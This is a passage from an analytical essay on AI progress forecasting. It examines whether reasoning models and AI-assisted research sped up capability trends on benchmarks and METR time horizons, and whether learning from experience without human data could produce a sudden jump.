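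The division between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also imprecise. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 as non-reasoning, but the model learned partly from the outputs of an early version of DeepSeek-R1. Some progress among the later "non-reasoning" models may therefore have come from RL. If so, the old trend looks steeper than it would have been without the switch to RL.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a break more formally on four measures: the index, METR's task horizons, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks). The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. They then added one more observation to the early part and repeated the test.

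On the first three measures, the best predictor was two straight lines, one for each group of models, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so it is unclear from these data whether the trend broke in late 2024 or progress had been accelerating all along.

### METR's task horizons

METR's measure has a more natural unit, the time a task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form,

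odds of success = (h ÷ t)^k

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. If k is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has odds of 1 to 2 on a four-hour task, so it succeeds a third of the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

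METR (2026) released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. It estimates a doubling time of 196.5 days for the full series since 2019 and 130.8 days for models from 2023 onwards, so progress since 2023 was about 1.5 times as fast as the long-run average. With the old tasks, the estimate for the later period was 165.3 days, so changing the tasks alone made recent progress look about a quarter faster.

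*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) divides the record into shorter periods. Horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in the first part of 2025. These rates correspond to growth of about 3.3-fold, 3.9-fold and 6.5-fold a year. Progress sped up over those two years, but without a very large jump. Epoch AI dates the change in METR's series to October 2024 and estimates a 40% speedup.

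Greenblatt thought there were fairly good arguments for much faster progress in 2025. If companies had scaled RL greatly and their large training runs had gone well, models might have reached eight-hour horizons by August. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is 1.8 doublings short, or about eight months at the pace of 2025. Progress sped up, but by less than the case for an overhang implied.

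Some of the measured speed-up may come from using human time as the scale for difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models moved through most of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, which would make progress in those years look too fast. But this can't explain 2025, when horizons were already past 30 minutes and grew even faster.

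Together, the index and the horizons point to a faster rate of progress rather than a sudden jump. Progress sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 2 based on the best models of any kind before and after 2024, and by a factor of two to three based on a comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models. Any jump was equivalent to less than a year of progress on the broad index and perhaps one to two years on mathematics and science questions, far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

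### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Within the same few months, companies used more RL and spent more compute on each answer, and their models began to write long chains of thought. Epoch AI's index cannot separate the effects of these changes. The progress of non-reasoning models in 2024 suggests that pretraining data and algorithms also improved.

WeirdML is the closest of the measures to a control, since it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent RL has not focused on work under such limits, and Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, where a single straight line fit all the scores best. This supports the view that RL caused the break on the other three measures, which consist mostly of mathematics and programming. But the WeirdML series includes only about a year of models from before the switch, so a real change could easily fail to show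 up.

The size of the lead is at least consistent with RL having caused it. By July 2025, when xAI's chart showed RL compute equal to pretraining compute, the reasoning trend was 1.7 years ahead. In the toy model of the overhang, a hundredfold increase in RL compute produces that lead if a tenfold increase in RL compute gives about half the gain of a tenfold increase in pretraining compute (s ≈ 0.5). Estimates of s from the training curves and small chess models ranged from 0.25 to 0.65. The agreement is loose because the lead also reflects everything else that changed.

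The later data fit the toy model less well. The model predicts that progress will slow once RL compute has caught up with pretraining compute, but the index shows no slowdown, and the reasoning trend stays close to a straight line until June 2026. Either the returns to RL improved or something else began driving progress.

### A second speed-up, with no new training method

Anthropic's progress appears to have sped up again in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks inside the company, about fifteen interviews, and internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025,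 though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Anthropic was already selling reasoning models for much of that earlier period, so its first adoption of RL can't explain the new speed-up. METR guesses that AI help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

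In the central measurement, scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

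The public index gives a rough check. The table runs from the record score of Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to that of Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). It splits this period at Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) for Anthropic and at GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) for all developers.

| Models | Points a year before the split | Points a year, split to June 2026 | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 times |
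| All developers' | 14.8 | 18.2 | 1.2 times |

The pattern matches METR's, with a larger speed-up at Anthropic than in the field as a whole. But the result depends heavily on the end date. By 1 September, Epoch AI had scored no model higher than Claude Fable 5. Including those twelve weeks without a new record reduces Anthropic's speed-up to 1.3 times and eliminates the field's.

A similar problem arose earlier in the year with Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's largest models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates its score from Anthropic's graph at about 161, compared with about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months before. That put Mythos Preview about four months ahead of the earlier trend of 15.7 points a year. The change in the rate of progress can look much more dramatic, depending on where the break in the trend is placed. The speed-up is 4.3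 times with the break at Opus 4.6 and 1.9 times with the break one model earlier.

Outsiders can't examine much of METR's case for AI as the cause, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what the claim would require. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If experiments and research labour matter equally, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because each further improvement is harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain from internal models. The similarity between these figures is encouraging for METR's account, but people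 are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra did not see the redacted material.

Tadepalli attributes less of the speed-up to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula for software progress, doubling both labour and research compute doubles progress, and labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Counting the extra research compute separately, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. The disagreement is partly about accounting, since the company might not have bought all of that compute without AI.

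By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its newest model at the time, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

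Google's report is a good reason not to infer faster progress from how much code AI writes. It does not contradict METR, because the companies use different indexes and may differ in how well they use AI for research. Google's view may be changing. According to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google leader, said in an interview published in late November that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

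The two companies' reports weaken the case that RL alone explains the sustained rise in the index. RL may still have contributed indirectly, by producing the coding models that now help with research. A new training method could therefore keep producing gains after its compute overhang is used up, and a trend line would not separate these indirect gains from the direct ones.

### Jumps these data could miss

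On the public index, a model released in September 2024 had to score about 5 points above the old trend to fall outside the trend's 90% range, so a jump worth less than about ten months of progress would have looked like ordinary variation. The data also record only release dates. Thirteen reasoning models set records in the 21 months after September 2024, about one every seven weeks, so a leap that took two weeks inside a company would appear as a single good release.

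METR's older tasks could miss jumps in AI's ability to complete long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because few of the tasks are that long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evaluations in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new version includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and progress on tasks with automatic checks still looks exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

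Judgement is harder to measure, and models are weaker at it. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There is no long series of scores on such tasks, so nobody can say whether reasoning models changed the rate of progress on them.

Even in software and research, progress on benchmarks may be a poor guide to progress on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from the index with those OpenAI and Google report from their staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap comes from extending METR's scale well past the tasks it was built on, and real work is also less clearly specified than test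 tasks. But OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted, so the speed-up on benchmarks may be larger than the speed-up in the work people can hand over to AI.

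## Whether learning without human data could still cause a jump

Reasoning models were first trained on human text, so RL started from a high level. A system that learned mostly from its own experience would have to learn basic abilities from scratch, as AlphaZero did, and for a long time it would look worse than the models people already use. Its developers would also have far larger data centres than DeepMind used for AlphaZero in 2017. If people noticed its progress only late, and developers could then immediately train it on huge clusters, the jump could be bigger than the one reasoning models caused.

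### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, made a detailed case for such a jump in June 2025. He sees the cortex, the outer layer of the human brain, as one fairly uniform learning algorithm that begins with almost no knowledge. The instructions for building a brain fit in the genome, yet humans used that one design to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that a fairly simple and very powerful learning method exists, that nobody has found it, and that language models do not use it.

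In his account, language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text. This takes them quickly to a high level but leaves them near the limit of what people already know. Companies push further with more compute and a lot of specialised engineering. To train an AI to run a restaurant, for example, a company might collect the emails and files of successful owners or build a simulated restaurant, whereas a human owner learns on the job.

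A brain-like system could not copy competence from text, so it would have to work its way up to using language and doing useful intellectual work. Until then it would attract little money or attention, because language models would do everything better. Byrnes thinks that any obstacle to making such a system superintelligent (far more capable than people in nearly every field) would also have to be overcome before it was useful at all. So by the time it became useful, most of the work would be done. He compares this to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to go far beyond it.

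He guesses that training would take a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train language models in 2022, and that the trained system would run on something like one gaming graphics card. He thinks going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take up to 30 person-years of research, while the scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions. He estimates that this would take zero to two years, and does not rule out that a single training run could go the whole way. AI help with research could shorten this period, but his argument does not depend on it.

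AlphaZero is fair support for the shape of this curve, since one training run took it from random play past the best programs. But it had an exact simulator and a clear result for every game. The compute figures depend on Byrnes's interpretation of how the brain computes, which is much harder to check.

### Would someone have found it already?

Christiano objects that people find and use valuable methods while those methods are still mediocre. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where large profits are at stake, but he offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and (arguably) the nuclear chain reaction. Suitcases are a poor comparison to AI, because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year to improve them. The chain reaction, which Yudkowsky also used as an example, is a better one.

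A second objection is that developers could use speed, scale and copying to make up for a system's weaknesses before it reaches human level, so it would improve gradually. Byrnes replies that gradual progress would require a bottleneck that lets the method do impressive things but holds it back from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't see what that would be.

The history of RL suggests some possible obstacles, such as the rare rewards that held up DeepMind's Atari programs for five years and the rounding errors that limited how well early RL runs on language models could perform. A brain-like method might avoid such problems, but its developers would still have to discover that it does.

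Readers who replied to Byrnes raised further doubts:

- Several designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, match the transformer without clearly beating it. One commenter took this as a sign that most gains come from scale. Another answered that all these designs may share the same limit.
- Byrnes argued that a language model trained without any language would never invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did. A commenter pointed to a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which groups of simulated agents came to exchange symbols with interpretable meanings.
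- The brain has about 100 trillion connections. If each needs one byte, the system needs 100 terabytes of memory, which is about 3,000 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. The commenter who made this comparison called it very rough.
- A new method might build on language models instead of replacing them, which would make the change less abrupt.

In one reply, a commenter explained how people could experience a jump even if ability rises smoothly. Suppose a job costs $100 when a person does it and $20 when a person only checks the AI's work. As AI improves, the cost falls towards $20 and stays there while somebody has to check. When the AI becomes reliable enough that nobody has to check, the cost drops almost to zero. The commenter expected a new method's memory and continual learning to be poor at first and improve step by step, but still expected a jump in usefulness.

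### How much compute would be waiting

The size of the jump depends heavily on how much compute the new method needs when it first matches the best existing systems.

The toy model of the overhang gives a rough estimate of this. Suppose a company that spends $40 billion a year, as Anthropic does, puts a tenth of that into one run. At the prices used earlier for DeepSeek's chips, $4 billion buys about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. As before, the old trend is a fourfold increase in training compute each year. The relative slope s now compares the new method with pretraining.

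| Compute at which the new method catches up | Increase still available | Lead if s = 1 | Lead if s = 1/3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^22 FLOP (roughly Byrnes's guess) | 200,000-fold | 8.8 years | 2.9 years |
| 3 × 10^23 (one estimate of a human lifetime's computation) | 6,700-fold | 6.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 10^26 (more than most Claude models of 2026) | 20-fold | 2.2 years | 0.7 years |
| 2 × 10^27 | none | 0 | 0 |

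These leads shrink if the old trend includes better algorithms. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly growth of 1.5 times from cheaper hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from more efficient algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. If the old trend is tenfold growth a year, every lead in the table falls by 40%.

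Byrnes would reject the assumption that the new method improves at close to the old rate, because his central argument is that it would improve far faster. The first column still covers the part of his view that others can most easily test. One commenter expected the opposite starting point, arguing that even if human-level AI eventually needs very little compute, developers will first achieve it with a lot and make it efficient later. That would put the new method near the bottom of the table.

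The table also assumes that existing chips suit the new method. A commenter asked Byrnes whether GPUs would remain useful for a design very different from today's neural networks. Genewein and colleagues mention brain-inspired chips and analogue computing among the possible changes. If a new method needed such hardware, companies would have to make it first, and the overhang would mostly disappear.

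### Silver's simulated world

David Silver and Richard Sutton wrote their 2025 essay together, but their companies plan to train AI on experience from different sources. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, which Kahn describes as Europe's largest seed round (a company's first major investment). *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written by Huang and Lin for Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, summarises the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." The agent is meant to learn from the consequences of its own actions in "a world built to teach it", starting with motor skills and ending with scientific discoveries.

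A simulated world runs as fast as its chips allow, so Ineffable can use data centres much as AlphaZero did, with thousands of copies practising at once. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply the computing, including NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Ineffable spent its whole first funding round on compute at the prices above, it would get about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, at least five times what Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. So a company less than a year old can already afford to test a new method at large scale. This is good evidence for the third premise of the overhang argument, that compute can move quickly.

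It provides little evidence about the first two premises. Press coverage of Ineffable up to September reports money, chips and staff, but no results. Three of the company's six new "cofounders" worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the StarCraft program that needed almost a million recorded human games to get started. Ineffable is now trying to build systems that learn a much wider range of tasks without starting from human data.

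### Sutton's real world

Sutton thinks agents should not learn from simulated worlds built by people. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with the two founders of Oak Lab, he calls synthetic data "a big mistake". His reason is what he calls the big world hypothesis, which holds that the real world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents. Any simulation is therefore tiny compared with the real world. An agent can only roughly approximate the world, and it has to keep adjusting that approximation to the part of the world it is in.

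Javed adds that simulators depend on human experts. To train a drone that steers by echoes, somebody would first have to work out what the right training data looks like. The interviewer objected that some self-driving companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed replied that large teams of engineers build those simulators and fix them whenever the real road differs from the simulation. He wants the agent to learn its own simulator from experience and correct it when it is wrong.

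The abstract in NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* describes a design that Sutton presented for such an agent. Every part of it keeps learning, and every parameter has its own learning speed, which the system also learns. The agent builds its own higher-level concepts in five steps. For example, a robot might:

1. pick out a feature of its experience, such as an open door;
2. set itself the task of making that feature occur;
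3. learn a way of acting that does so;
4. learn to predict what happens when it acts that way;
5. use the prediction in its plans.

This is a self-generated curriculum that doesn't require an opponent. Oak Lab hopes to build a 20-watt agent with a trillion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*.

A system that learns in real time from the real world gets one day of experience per day, which could greatly slow a jump. Copying trained agents would reduce this delay. Sutton expects people to do this and let the copies keep learning, so nobody would have to repeat the early training. If the 20-watt goal were met, a 100-megawatt data centre could power about 5 million agents (ignoring cooling), which together would collect more than 13,000 years of experience every day. Developers would then need a way to merge what the copies learn, an ability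 Byrnes counts among the advantages of digital minds.

Running more copies of an AI can't shorten a series of experiments in which each depends on the last. A thousand farms can test a thousand fertilisers in one season, but the season still takes months. A problem that needs ten four-month rounds takes more than three years however many agents work on it. Learning to write software involves few such delays, so a jump there could be quick, but medicine and farming would lag behind.

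Sutton and Javed's approach may also arrive gradually. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, Sutton rejected the idea that a language model is a good starting point for learning from experience, because nothing in its training defines what makes an action good. In the later interview, Javed accepts pretraining but objects that companies stop the model's learning when they release it. He counts Cursor's code-completion model, which the company updates with data from its users, as an early and inefficient form of continual learning. If companies can add continual learning to language models bit by bit, customers may see a series of upgrades rather than one sudden change.

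### Google DeepMind on paradigm shifts

Genewein and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change. Evolutions add to today's method, for example with longer memory, continual learning or training in interactive environments. They count the move to RL as an evolution, although they report that later stages of training, including synthetic RL tasks, have begun to use as much compute as pretraining or more. Paradigm shifts replace the basic design or training procedure, such as by pretraining with RL. They expect a shift when developers reach the limit of evolving the current method, and they call predicting its effects "near impossible".

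They think today's method may well develop fairly smoothly into human-level AI and beyond. They also attribute most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small improvements, and only a few to breakthroughs like the transformer. Both are reasons to expect gradual progress. But they acknowledge that fixing some faults of current systems might require a major change, such as no longer training on large collected datasets.

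One possible reason for such a change is what they call the abstraction barrier. A model trained on human writing inherits human concepts. They think a model trained with today's methods on an equally large body of text written before Newton would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. If that is right, a system needs to form new concepts from raw observation to make such advances, which is an argument for learning from experience.

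The need for physical experiments would also slow any gains. New concepts are useful only if they predict what happens, so someone has to test them against the physical world. Faster computers don't speed up chemical reactions, and no computer can simulate a new organism precisely enough to replace the experiment. Genewein and colleagues call this the embodied bottleneck and say it could hold the growth of intelligence to the pace of empirical science. The more AI needs a second switch because simulations and text are not enough, the less likely that switch is to produce a jump within weeks.

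This applies less to mathematics and software, where a computer can check new ideas immediately. Genewein and colleagues list AI results from 2026 that include a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with machine-checked proofs. Even if the barrier exists, systems trained largely on human text have found new mathematics.

### What expert belief is worth here

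Silver and Sutton know more about RL than almost anyone, and both have committed their work to learning from experience. That is good evidence that the approach deserves a serious attempt, but weak evidence of a jump, because their companies' stated aims are about what the method will eventually do, not how fast it will get there. A $5 billion valuation doesn't mean that investors expect success either. If success would be worth $1 trillion, a one in 200 chance of it justifies the price.

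Byrnes does make a claim about speed, but he has no comparable record of building such systems, and the success of language models has been awkward for him. In an interview in early 2026 he said he had never had a firm view of how far they would go, and that their progress would probably have surprised him. He no longer says they will plateau. He compares them to chess engines, which keep getting better at chess, and expects them to stay weaker than people at work far from their training data.

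The mathematical results of 2026 count against that view, since the models could not have copied those proofs from people. But the results don't meet Byrnes's own test, which is harder. He asked for an AI that could found a company and take it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

The strangest feature of his forecast is that it predicts almost no early evidence. A brain-like method would look like a toy until shortly before it overtook everything, so a quiet year fits both his view and the view that no such method is coming. Some observations would still separate a sudden rise from a gradual one:

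| What to watch | Points to a sudden rise | Points to a gradual one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute used by the first system without human data to match language models at ordinary office work | A small fraction of the largest runs | Close to the largest runs |
| Continual learning in products | Absent or useless, then suddenly good | Poor at first, better with each release |
| Skills learned in simulated worlds | Carry over to real tasks | Need long practice in the real world |
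| Language models on problems unlike their training data | Stall while other scores rise | Keep improving |

Anyone can start on the first row now by plotting the performance of small systems that learn without human data against their compute. Self-play pretraining is one example, though it produces models that still predict text far worse than models trained on text. The best available warning would be a steep rise in performance over several orders of magnitude of compute, on a task that matters outside games. Ineffable could publish such a result within a few years if its method works.
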